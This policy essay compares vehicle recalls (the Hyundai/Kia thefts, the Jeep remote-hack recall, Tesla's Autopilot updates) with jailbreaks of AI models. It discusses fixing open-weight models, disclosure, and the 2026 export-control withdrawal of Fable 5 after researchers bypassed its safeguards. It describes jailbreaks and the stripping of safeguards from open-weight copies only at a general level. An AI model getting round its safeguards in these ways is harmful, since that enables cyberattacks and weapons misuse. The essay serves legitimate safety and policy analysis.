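In April 2023 a group of state attorneys general asked NHTSA to order a recall, on the grounds that thieves could easily bypass the cars' ignition switches and that the cars lacked immobilisers (Michigan Attorney General's Office, *AG Nessel Joins States Calling for Recall of Theft-Prone Hyundai and Kia*, 2023). NHTSA refused in June. Top Class Actions (2023) reports that it did so because federal rules did not require immobilisers and because the agency does not count hotwiring by criminals when it decides whether a recall is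 necessary.

The states later got much of what they wanted through a settlement. In December 2025, the two companies agreed with 35 attorneys general to fit the metal sleeve free to any affected car, including those with the software, and to put immobilisers in all future cars they sell in the United States. The companies estimated that the sleeves could cost more than $500 million. CBT News puts the number of cars at 7 million and the deadline for owners at the end of March 2027, so some cars may get the sleeve more than six years after thefts began to rise.

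The settlement pays much less to victims, up to $4.5 million in restitution, or about 64 cents per car. Owners qualify only if they had the software or an appointment to get it and suffered a theft or attempted theft on or after 29 April 2025. Owners had separately won a $145 million class settlement, which an appeals court upheld in January 2026, according to *9th Circ. Upholds Hyundai, Kia Theft Defect Settlement* (Clough, 2026).

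Cities and insurers sued as well. In June 2025 the same appeals court let negligence claims by cities in Ohio and Wisconsin go ahead, reasoning that the companies could have foreseen the thefts, according to the law firm Dechert. In *City of Buffalo v. Hyundai Motor Am. Inc* (2025), the Ninth Circuit asked New York's highest court whether the companies owed cities in that state a duty of care. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which had argued against such a duty, lists the case as settled in April.

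About 200 insurers are seeking more than $1 billion for claims they paid. In September 2026 the Ninth Circuit revived their case against the Korean parent companies, but the ruling concerned whether a US court has jurisdiction over the parents, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Says Hyundai, Kia Parent Cos. Can't Slip Theft MDL*. No court has yet decided whether the parent companies must pay.

### What the thefts have in common with a jailbreak

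The Kia Boys exploited a missing part rather than hacking software, but in other respects their thefts resemble a public jailbreak more than most car hacks do. Someone published a technique, strangers with little skill copied it, and many of the people harmed had no connection to the maker. One woman who spoke at the announcement of the states' settlement had lost her mother when a stolen Kia hit her parents' car.

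The Hyundai and Kia cars had the same weakness in 2015 as in 2022, but by 2022 more people knew how to use it. By the time the videos spread, the companies had more than a decade of cars to repair. The thefts are a good reason to fix a serious jailbreak even if it scores low for discoverability.

Hyundai and Kia still had two advantages over the developer of an open-weight model. They knew the identification number of every affected car, so they could write to the owners and count the repairs. The owners also wanted to keep thieves out, whereas someone who plans to misuse an AI model has no reason to install a fix. Each repaired car left one fewer for thieves to take, but a fix that reached 99% of a model's copies might not stop that person, who needs only one copy without it.

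### R155's duties after production ends

Under paragraph 2.7 of R155, the post-production phase lasts until no vehicle of the type is operational, so a carmaker must keep monitoring its old cars and mitigating their vulnerabilities. The regulation has no exception for types with only a few hundred cars left. It also doesn't require the carmaker to get a fix into every car, and an owner may ignore a request to bring the car to a dealer.

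Enforcement becomes harder as a car ages. Withdrawing a type approval does little to a carmaker that no longer sells the type. An authority could withdraw the company's CSMS certificate for neglecting its old cars, but putting the approval of its current models at risk would be a drastic response to a flaw in a fifteen-year-old car. Withdrawing the certificate would also have no effect on a company that has stopped making cars.

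In May 2026, Germany asked UN regulators for guidance on the legal basis of these duties and on which authority is responsible. Its paper, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, compares R155 with the UN rule on driver-assistance systems. That rule requires carmakers to report each year on how the systems operate, but only until production ends. Germany also asked what happens to safety when a manufacturer shuts down, a question that owners of Fisker's electric cars faced when the company went bankrupt in 2024.

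Another proposal before the same meeting would address a smaller obstacle, which is that a company willing to fix an old car could find it no longer has an active approval to amend. The proposal would make clear that a carmaker can extend an approval to cover a software update for cars already on the road, even if it has stopped making them.

### Open-weight models and older hosted models

People who have downloaded an open-weight model can keep their copies and strip out the safeguards, so they may not need a jailbreak. After someone reports a vulnerability, the developer can release a better-protected version and warn the companies it knows are using the old one, but existing copies of the old version will keep working.

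Many of those users are ordinary businesses. In a report dated 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of two US House committees found that American startups and large companies were adopting Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to customise (described in The Record, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*, 2026). The chairs' examples include Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, but these don't establish what share of American companies use the models. The chairs consider this adoption a security risk and want to keep the models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure.

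They also warned that removing the models later would take years. If that is right, a company that learns of a serious flaw in its model may have to keep using the model for some time. Unlike a criminal with a private copy, such a company wants to be safe. If someone tells it about the flaw, it can put its own classifier in front of the model or limit what the model can do. Developers of open-weight models should therefore keep a mailing list for security warnings, which would cost almost nothing.

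Older hosted models are easier to deal with because the developer can still add safeguards to them. Developers keep old versions running after releasing new ones because businesses test their products with a particular version. But a developer may have little interest in adding safeguards to a model that brings in less money each month, and a classifier trained for the newest model also needs testing on each older one.

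An old model may also be part of a new model's safeguards. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 answers requests that Fable 5's classifier has blocked. This is sensible if Opus 4.8 refuses to give dangerous help with them or is too weak to do so. Anthropic should therefore test any jailbreak reported for Fable 5 on both models.

Once a developer switches off a hosted model everywhere, including on its partners' cloud platforms, its duties to users can end because the public can no longer use the model. The developer must still protect the stored parameters from theft. R155's rule that the duty lasts as long as the product is in use works well for hosted models. It would not work for an open-weight model, because someone may still have a copy in thirty years and the developer has no way of knowing.

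### Measures that still work without a fix

#### Testing before release

Testing matters most for open-weight models because the developer can't withdraw the weights after release. The tests should assume that the safeguards have been removed. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe such a test in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss, the researchers made copies that were as capable as possible at biology and hacking. These copies performed worse than o3, a hosted OpenAI model of the time, and added only slightly to the biological capabilities already available from other open-weight models. OpenAI considered these results when it decided to release the model.

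The result is useful but cannot stay valid indefinitely, because people may later find better ways to get dangerous work out of the same parameters, or connect the model to tools that did not exist when OpenAI tested it. A developer should therefore leave a wide margin between what the altered model can do and what would be unacceptable.

#### Leaving dangerous material out of training data

A model that never learned something dangerous has less for an attacker to unlock. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by filtering text that could help with biological weapons out of the training data for models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models did about as well as others on unrelated tasks and resisted attempts to teach them the missing material afterwards, even with 300 million tokens (word fragments) of it.

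However, the filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, so an attacker with the right documents would get some help. The models were also small, and a more capable one might infer more of the missing information. Filtering would probably do less to prevent cyberattacks, because attacking software takes largely the same knowledge as writing and repairing it.

#### Filters run by hosting companies

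Many people use open-weight models through a hosting company, since the largest ones need expensive computers. The host can use classifiers to filter out misuse and can close accounts, much as the developer of a closed model does. These measures make misuse harder for people with little money or skill, who can do a lot of damage when a method is easy enough, as the Kia thefts show. A determined group with its own computers can still avoid them. A host without classifiers could attract the customers that others turn away, so classifiers work best if all the large hosts use them.

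#### Support periods stated in advance

The EU Cyber Resilience Act will require makers of most connected products to state how long they will provide security updates, normally at least five years. Buyers can then plan a replacement before support ends, but makers can also use a short support period as an excuse not to fix older products. The oldest Hyundais and Kias were about 12 years old when their update came out and might have received nothing under a five-year limit.

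R155 sets no end date for whole vehicles, but regulators are discussing one for parts. In April 2026 Japan asked for clarification of an "end of support period" in draft rules for approving electronic units separately from the car.

For a hosted model, the developer should give a retirement date and keep the safeguards up to date until then. For an open-weight model, the developer could not keep a promise to fix every copy, but it could promise to accept reports and issue warnings for a fixed number of years.

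#### Protecting likely targets

If nobody can repair the model, defenders may still be able to protect the systems an attacker would use it against. A steering wheel lock works no matter how the thief learned to start the car. Similarly, a patched hospital server resists attacks no matter which AI model helped write them.

Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) give an example from biology in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*. Companies that make DNA to order use software to check orders for dangerous sequences. The team found that freely available AI tools could redesign toxins so that this software often missed them. They couldn't withdraw the AI tools, so they worked with the software's makers to improve the screening. The improved software still missed about 3% of the redesigned sequences that seemed most likely to work.

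This approach is probably the most promising for models already in circulation, but it shifts the cost to other people. American cities and insurers paid for the thefts first and are still trying to get their money back. A small water company that has to improve its security because of someone else's AI model is unlikely to recover anything. Governments should probably pay for some of this protection, and could ask developers to contribute.

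### Whether to publish a flaw that nobody can patch

Coordinated disclosure normally ends with publication because by then users have had a chance to install the fix. If there will never be a fix, waiting 60 days or a year does not make publication safer. An attacker could use a published jailbreak of an open-weight model for as long as copies exist. The Kia videos are a strong argument for secrecy, since they caused a national crime wave by publicizing a weakness that few people had exploited.

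There are also good reasons to publish. Criminals may find the flaw anyway, and owners who don't know about it cannot buy a wheel lock or choose another car. Secrecy protects the maker from pressure. Hyundai and Kia did not launch their software campaign until 2023, well after the videos had spread, and they probably would not have acted sooner if nobody had known. Other researchers also need some detail to check the claim and to avoid repeating the mistake in the next model.

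Both sides are partly right, because they are often talking about different information. In 2021, the Highway Loss Data Institute published figures on how few Hyundais and Kias had immobilisers. Insurers and buyers could use these figures, which, unlike the videos, didn't show how to start a car. A report on an open-weight model can likewise name the affected versions, the kinds of harm and the precautions a business should take, without including a working attack prompt.

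The full method should stay private unless defenders need it and cannot get it any other way, and Transluce's policy already allows this. Wittmann and colleagues went further by placing their sensitive data with an independent biosecurity organisation, which decides who may see it. This lets researchers check the work without the data becoming public. Someone has to run such a scheme and refuse some applicants, but this seems worth the effort for the most dangerous jailbreaks.

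Sometimes the method is already public when the developer hears of it. The developer should then confirm the flaw and tell people how to protect themselves, because staying silent would no longer keep the method from attackers. It still should not repeat the working prompt, because many more people may read a company's announcement than the forum where the prompt first appeared.

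## Recalling a car or withdrawing a model

A carmaker that finds a dangerous flaw in its cars can recall them, and owners usually keep driving them until they are repaired. When the US government used export controls in response to a jailbreak of Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic switched the model off for everyone for almost three weeks. Officials used export controls because American law has detailed rules for recalling a car but none for withdrawing an AI model.

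### How a US safety recall works

The manufacturer normally decides whether a recall is needed. If it determines that its vehicles have a safety defect or violate a federal safety standard, it must notify NHTSA and start a recall. It must do so within five working days of when it "knew or should have known" of the problem, according to a letter from NHTSA (2021) to Tesla.

NHTSA can also investigate and ask for a recall, and manufacturers usually agree. If one refuses, NHTSA can order the recall, but it must first let the manufacturer argue that there is no defect. The manufacturer can then challenge the order in court.

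Once a recall starts, the manufacturer must write to owners about the defect, the danger and how to get the remedy. It must repair the car for free, replace it, or refund the price minus depreciation. Dealers may not hand over a recalled new car until they have fixed it. The manufacturer then sends NHTSA quarterly reports on how many cars it has repaired, and NHTSA publishes them.

Owners don't always have to take a recalled car in for repair. The law requires notice, a free remedy and records, so a manufacturer that fixes a safety defect with an over-the-air update still has to file a recall.

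### The 2015 Jeep recall

In October 2014 the security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek told Fiat Chrysler about a flaw in the internet-connected radio in Jeeps and other models. In March 2015 they reported that they could use the radio to send commands to the rest of the car, and said they would present their work at a conference in August. In May they said an attacker could reach the radio over the mobile network as well as by Wi-Fi. Someone across the country could therefore interfere with the steering and brakes, though mostly at low speed.

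The company already knew part of this. Its American arm, FCA US (2015), told NHTSA in a chronology that in January 2014 a contractor's security test had found an open communications port on the radio. The radio's supplier started work on improvements immediately, and new cars began to get them in July 2014, but owners of older cars had to wait until July 2015.

Claims Journal's *Fiat Chrysler Didn’t Notify Regulators About Hack Risk for 18 Months* (2015) quotes a spokesman as saying that Fiat Chrysler did not know the precise means of the attack until July. That may be true, but the company had known about the open port for a year and a half. It also objected to the researchers publishing "how-to" information that could help criminals.

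FCA US first planned an ordinary service update, told NHTSA about it on 15 July, and released the software the next day. On 21 July the magazine Wired described how the researchers had taken control of a Jeep that its reporter was driving, and NHTSA asked for a recall the same day. FCA US filed one on 23 July.

FCA US never accepted that the flaw was a defect in the legal sense. It agreed to a recall anyway, "in the interest of protecting its customers", according to its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 15V-461* (2015). The filing covers 1,416,376 vehicles and describes two remedies.

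The first was a block on the mobile network. Sprint, the network operator, closed remote access to the open port nationwide, by 23 July according to FCA US and on 24 July according to the researchers. This protected every car from long-range attacks without owners having to do anything. An attacker within about 30 metres could still reach some cars, but FCA US said these were only the roughly 3% whose owners subscribed to a mobile hotspot.

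The software update also dealt with the short-range risk. Owners could download it, have a dealer install it for free, or wait for FCA US to mail it to them on a USB stick. Mailing it spared owners a trip to the dealer, but it also taught them to plug a stick from the mail into their car, and a criminal could send a fake one.

FCA US's *Recall Quarterly Report 15V-461* (2017) shows how the repairs progressed:

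| Report filed | Vehicles remedied | Share of the recall |
|---|---|---|
| October 2015 | 537,305 | 38% |
| January 2016 | 967,732 | 68% |
| July 2016 | 1,134,759 | 80% |
| October 2016 | 1,359,882 | 96% |
| July 2017 | 1,397,612 | 99% |

Hyundai and Kia's campaign, which was not a recall, had updated only about 40% of eligible cars after nearly two years. The recall's formal notices may explain part of the difference, but so may the USB sticks and the fact that the Jeeps and other recalled vehicles were much newer. The figures also call for some caution because they include cars that needed no remedy, and FCA US gave no reason for the jump of 225,000 between July and October 2016.

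NHTSA also opened an inquiry on 24 July 2015 into whether FCA US had recalled the right vehicles, whether the remedy worked and whether the radio's manufacturer had sold similar units for other cars (NHTSA, *ODI Resume*, 2015). In August FCA US recalled another 7,810 vehicles. The agency's closing summary, reproduced in *Chrysler Defect Investigation RQ15004*, lists 30 complaints of suspected hacking or theft, 26 of which came after the magazine article. NHTSA confirmed none of them as hacking and concluded that the remedies appeared to have worked.

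The Jeep recall is a precedent for acting on a researcher's demonstration before anyone gets hurt. When NHTSA opened its inquiry, it had no record of complaints, crashes or injuries. But Fiat Chrysler took nine months from the researchers' first report to fix the older cars, and it filed a recall only after the story became public.

### NHTSA's letters to Tesla

In August 2021 NHTSA began investigating Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, after a series of crashes involving parked emergency vehicles. The investigation covered 765,000 cars, and by October the agency had identified 12 such crashes, according to *U.S. NHTSA asks Tesla why it did not recall Autopilot system*. In late September Tesla sent cars an over-the-air update that helped them detect flashing emergency lights in the dark, but it did not file a recall.

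NHTSA told Tesla in a letter on 12 October that any manufacturer that sends an update to mitigate a defect posing an unreasonable safety risk must also file a recall notice. It asked whether Tesla intended to file one and, if not, on what technical or legal grounds. Tesla had until 1 November to respond and faced penalties of up to about $115 million if it did not.

NHTSA asked Tesla to assess whether the update would have changed the timing or outcome of the crashes under investigation. If the update would have prevented the crashes, Tesla would have had trouble describing it as a mere improvement. An AI regulator could usefully ask a developer whether a new classifier would have blocked misuse that the developer had already found in its logs.

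AI developers often change their safeguards without telling anyone. A developer could reasonably file a formal notice when it changes a safeguard to fix a serious reported jailbreak, but filing one for every change would make the important notices easy to miss. Businesses that rely on the model would learn from the notice that earlier versions had been vulnerable, and could check their own records for misuse.

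A separate order concerned drivers testing Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" software, whom Tesla required to sign confidentiality agreements. NHTSA told Tesla that these agreements might hinder the agency's access to safety information, according to Insurance Journal's *Safety Regulator Questions Tesla on No Recall With Autopilot Update* (2021). NHTSA relies partly on drivers' complaints to discover defects, and a tester who feared breaking a contract might not report one. Confidentiality agreements in jailbreak bounties pose the same problem, so a law on model recalls should allow researchers to report to the authority despite any agreement they have signed.

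NHTSA (2022) later upgraded the Autopilot investigation to a more detailed engineering analysis. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars over the system's controls on driver attention and fixed them over the air.

### The Fable 5 withdrawal, day by day

This account of the main events comes from Anthropic's statements and two press reconstructions, *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) and Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Times are Eastern.

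| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to trusted partners |
| By 11 June | Amazon researchers find a way past Fable 5's safeguards and tell Anthropic |
| 11 June | Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, tells White House officials and then Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent |
| 12 June, 1 pm | The government calls Anthropic and, according to a source at the company, gives it 90 minutes to take both models down |
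| 12 June, 5:21 pm | Anthropic receives the export-control directive |
| 12 June, about 10 pm | Users lose access |
| 14–16 June | Anthropic's technical staff go to Washington for talks, which end without agreement |
| 23 June | A customer sues the government |
| 26 June | The Commerce Department lets certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The department lifts the controls on both models |
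| 1 July | Fable 5 returns to the public |

Herrera and Nolan report that Jassy brought up the Fable 5 jailbreak on 11 June during a call about something else, and that he also told Bessent he worried about the hacking abilities of every company's most advanced models. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors. At least five other companies called officials that evening and the next morning.

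The directive required a licence before any foreign national, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic, could use either model. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it blocked everyone from using both. Its other models stayed available.

### What the government and Anthropic said about the jailbreak

David Sacks, a White House adviser, gave the government's version on social media. He said that a trusted partner had found a jailbreak, that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model, and that the administration had reluctantly imposed the controls after Amodei refused (Fortune, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, 2026). He also said the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon operable (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026).

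Other officials were angrier about Anthropic's attitude than about the flaw. One accused the company of "recklessness" in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Officials had told Anthropic that the release would be the first test of the president's new executive order on AI, and felt the company had brushed them off.

The two sides already distrusted each other. According to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), officials had threatened export controls a couple of weeks earlier, after learning that a foreign organisation with alleged ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos. A source close to Anthropic said the company had cut off that access without needing to be threatened.

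Anthropic denied refusing to fix anything. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the night of the shutdown, the company complained that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. Anthropic also said it had received explicit approval to release the model.

Anthropic's strongest evidence is that weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities. Amazon's researchers had also used Fable 5 to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic found that at least eight other models could write such code, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small, cheap models.

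Katie Moussouris, the bug bounty pioneer, reached a similar conclusion after Anthropic showed her Amazon's report. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she describes the behaviour in the report as ordinary defensive work. She believed she was the only outside expert who had read Amazon's report.

These findings make the shutdown look disproportionate because they show that the particular results in Amazon's report were unremarkable. But they can't show what else the same method might have obtained from Fable 5 with more effort. According to Fox Business, officials claim that the method opened up the full hacking abilities of the stronger model. Anthropic says it didn't, and outsiders can't check because Amazon has not published its report.

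The government has said little more on the record. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told Congress in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. He said assessing models was CAISI's job, according to S&P Global (2026). Anthropic says CAISI considered Fable 5's original safeguards extraordinarily strong. If both statements are accurate, the government should explain why a worldwide ban was still justified despite those safeguards.

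### How the withdrawal differed from a recall

Anthropic objected to "recalling a commercial model" over a narrow jailbreak, but the withdrawal of Fable 5 was harsher than a vehicle recall in almost every way.

| Question | Jeep, 2015 | Fable 5, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What was the legal test? | Whether a defect posed an unreasonable risk to safety | Whether controls on emerging technology were essential to national security, and whether foreign military intelligence might obtain it |
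| What evidence was there? | The researchers' report, and a public filing describing the flaw | Amazon's unpublished report and the government's own unpublished evaluation |
| Could the company respond? | Yes, in calls over several days and, if NHTSA had tried to order a recall, in a formal process | Yes, in calls on the day of the directive; the two sides disagree about how much warning there was |
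| What did the action cover? | Named models with certain radios, which owners could keep driving | Two models, for every foreign national and in practice every user |
| What was the remedy? | A network block and free software | A stricter classifier, developed during the shutdown |
| How did it end? | With completion reports and a published NHTSA review | With a letter from the Commerce Department, which can reimpose the controls |

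The legal test is the biggest difference. Export law let the government act without deciding whether Fable 5 was defective. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the directive relied partly on a rule about military intelligence in certain countries, such as China and Russia, yet restricted foreigners from every country.

Lawyers also dispute whether using a hosted model counts as an export, since the user receives an answer while the model stays on the company's servers. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the export-control bureau advised that remote use of software did not count. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the government's reading a considerable stretch, but discusses one possible argument for it, that foreign companies can copy a model's abilities by collecting huge numbers of its answers. Rozenshtein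 finds the legal framework at least plausible on its face. The customer who sued, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, argued that the directive exceeded the government's powers.

The shutdown also covered Mythos 5, although a way past Fable 5's safeguards gave Mythos 5's vetted partners little they didn't already have. Officials may have included Mythos 5 because of the earlier dispute over foreign access, but that was a separate problem and called for a separate decision.

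Anthropic also did not get clear conditions for staying online. The letter of 30 June records its commitments to detect and address security risks, work with the government on standards for releases, and report malicious activity. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) notes that the letter sets no criteria for reimposing the controls and does not guarantee notice, a hearing or an appeal. A European authority that withdraws a carmaker's R155 certificate can at least cite a list of requirements.

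### What a recall law for models would need

Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe models, under a law that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. Kessler expects more rules on releases, though he told Congress that more regulation doesn't necessarily improve national security. A recall law would have to define what counts as a defect, require findings to be published, provide measures short of shutdown and allow for review.

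#### A defined defect

A jailbreak alone can't be enough to justify withdrawing a model, because every model has some. Anthropic was probably right that such a standard would halt all new releases. A workable standard could set two conditions. First, an outside test must confirm that the jailbreak gives serious help with weapons or cyberattacks, beyond what people can get from other models without a jailbreak. Second, the developer must have failed to contain the jailbreak by the deadline.

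The second part would address the officials' complaint that Anthropic did not take them seriously. It would also give developers a good reason to cooperate, since fixing the vulnerability quickly would avoid a finding of defect.

The severity scales that Anthropic and others have drafted could supply the details, provided someone other than the developer can set the final rating. Carmakers have no numerical threshold for recalls, but they can rely on decades of past recalls and court decisions.

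#### Published findings

The authority should give the developer its full evidence when it issues the order. Within about a week, it should publish a summary naming the affected model, the kind of harm and the tests that support the finding. The Jeep filing described the danger in a few paragraphs without explaining how to attack a car.

Some evidence may come from intelligence agencies. According to an unnamed White House official in *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026), the National Security Agency had looked at Amazon's findings before the directive. Classified evidence could go to the developer's staff with security clearance, and to a judge if the case reached court. The public summary would have to disclose that this evidence existed, so that readers knew the case did not rest only on the published tests.

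#### Measures short of shutdown

CNAS proposes matching the government's response to the severity of the jailbreak. Its options range from patching the jailbreak, through wider corrections to the safeguards and limiting access to people with verified identities, to cutting off the public. A law could arrange the measures like this:

1. The authority orders temporary protection within three days, and the model stays available.
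2. If that fails, the developer sends all requests on the affected subject to a weaker model.
3. If people can still get through, only verified users keep the affected abilities.
4. If nothing else works, the developer withdraws the model from the public, while vetted defenders keep access.

The second measure relies on a classifier to recognise which requests to redirect, and a jailbreak may be able to fool the classifier.

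Three days would also be too long if criminals were already using a universal jailbreak to attack hospitals. In such a case, the authority should be able to skip to the fourth measure, as long as it gives its reasons in writing. Sprint's block on the Jeep's open port is a good example to follow in most other emergencies, since it removed the worst danger within days without taking away anyone's car.

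#### Review and a way back

An emergency order should expire after 14 days unless the authority publishes a finding of defect. The developer should be able to appeal to a court quickly, and customers should have a chance to explain what they would lose. The order should state what would end it, such as an outside test showing that the jailbreak and its close variants no longer work.

Rozenshtein points out that Amodei had proposed something similar days before the directive. Amodei wanted the government to be able to block a dangerous model based on outside assessments, with protection against political favouritism. That protection seems important because Anthropic was fighting the Pentagon in court at the time. A decision based on published tests would be easier to defend against suspicions of revenge, whether or not they were justified.

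Under these rules, officials would probably have ordered temporary protection on 12 June, to be in place by the 15th, and CAISI would have spent the weekend trying Amazon's method on Fable 5 and on other companies' models. If its results had matched Anthropic's, there would have been no defect and the order would have ended. If Fable 5 had given attackers much more help than the others, officials could have taken stronger measures with evidence they could publish.

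### The cost to people who defend computer systems

Withdrawing a model takes it away from defenders as well as attackers. Security teams use such models to find vulnerabilities in their own software, fix them and test the fixes. Moussouris argues that nobody can remove the ability described in Amazon's report without making a model worse at this work. More than 80 security executives signed an open letter that called the threat overstated.

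Attackers could still turn to other models, including open-weight ones that no US order can switch off. If Anthropic's tests are right, attackers kept almost all the capabilities that Amazon's report had demonstrated. Defenders lost access to a more capable tool, and Anthropic's partners also lost Mythos 5.

The damage in June was probably smaller than some critics suggested. Fable 5 had been public for only three days, so few organisations can have depended on it, and Claude Opus 4.8 was still available. Withdrawing a model that hospitals and banks had used for a year would be much worse. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns that companies may have a model built into internal tools and automated systems, some of which switch to the newest version by themselves. Such a company might not know what had stopped working until customers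 complained.

Contracts may not help much either. The law firm Spencer Fane notes that an 18-day suspension falls between the short outages for which providers typically give credits and the long ones that might let a customer cancel. It advises customers to ask for a plan to move to another model. Customers who use the model for security work should test the substitute in advance, since a weaker model may miss vulnerabilities the original would have found.

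A serious enough jailbreak would still justify withdrawing the model. Suppose a model gave any user reliable instructions for shutting down a power grid. Defenders would lose little from two weeks without it compared with the damage from even one successful attack. The case for withdrawal is weakest when attackers can get the same help from other models, because the public then loses the use of the model and gets very little protection.

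Governments can reduce the disruption of withdrawing a model by deciding beforehand who keeps access. The Commerce Department took two weeks to exempt a group of trusted partners, many of whom had been using Anthropic's models with the government's knowledge. If a list had been ready, these partners could have kept access throughout. The list should include some small organisations, such as volunteer groups that maintain widely used free software, because large companies can more easily afford alternatives.

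### Anthropic's pause on new releases

A developer can avoid much of this disruption by holding a model back before anyone relies on it. On 26 June, the day the government eased the controls on Mythos 5, OpenAI limited its new models to a small group of partners at the government's request. OpenAI described this as a short-term step before wider release.

Anthropic has since gone further without being ordered to. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. The closest equivalent for a carmaker would be keeping a new model at the factory until its engineers had fixed a security problem. Customers have to wait for the new product but can keep using what they already have.

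The pause doesn't fix jailbreaks in the models Anthropic has already released, which still need the same monitoring and repairs. Because the pause is voluntary, Anthropic can decide for itself when the filters are good enough. Before resuming releases, Anthropic should publish the standard it used and let an outside body such as CAISI or the UK AI Security Institute report whether the new filters meet that standard.
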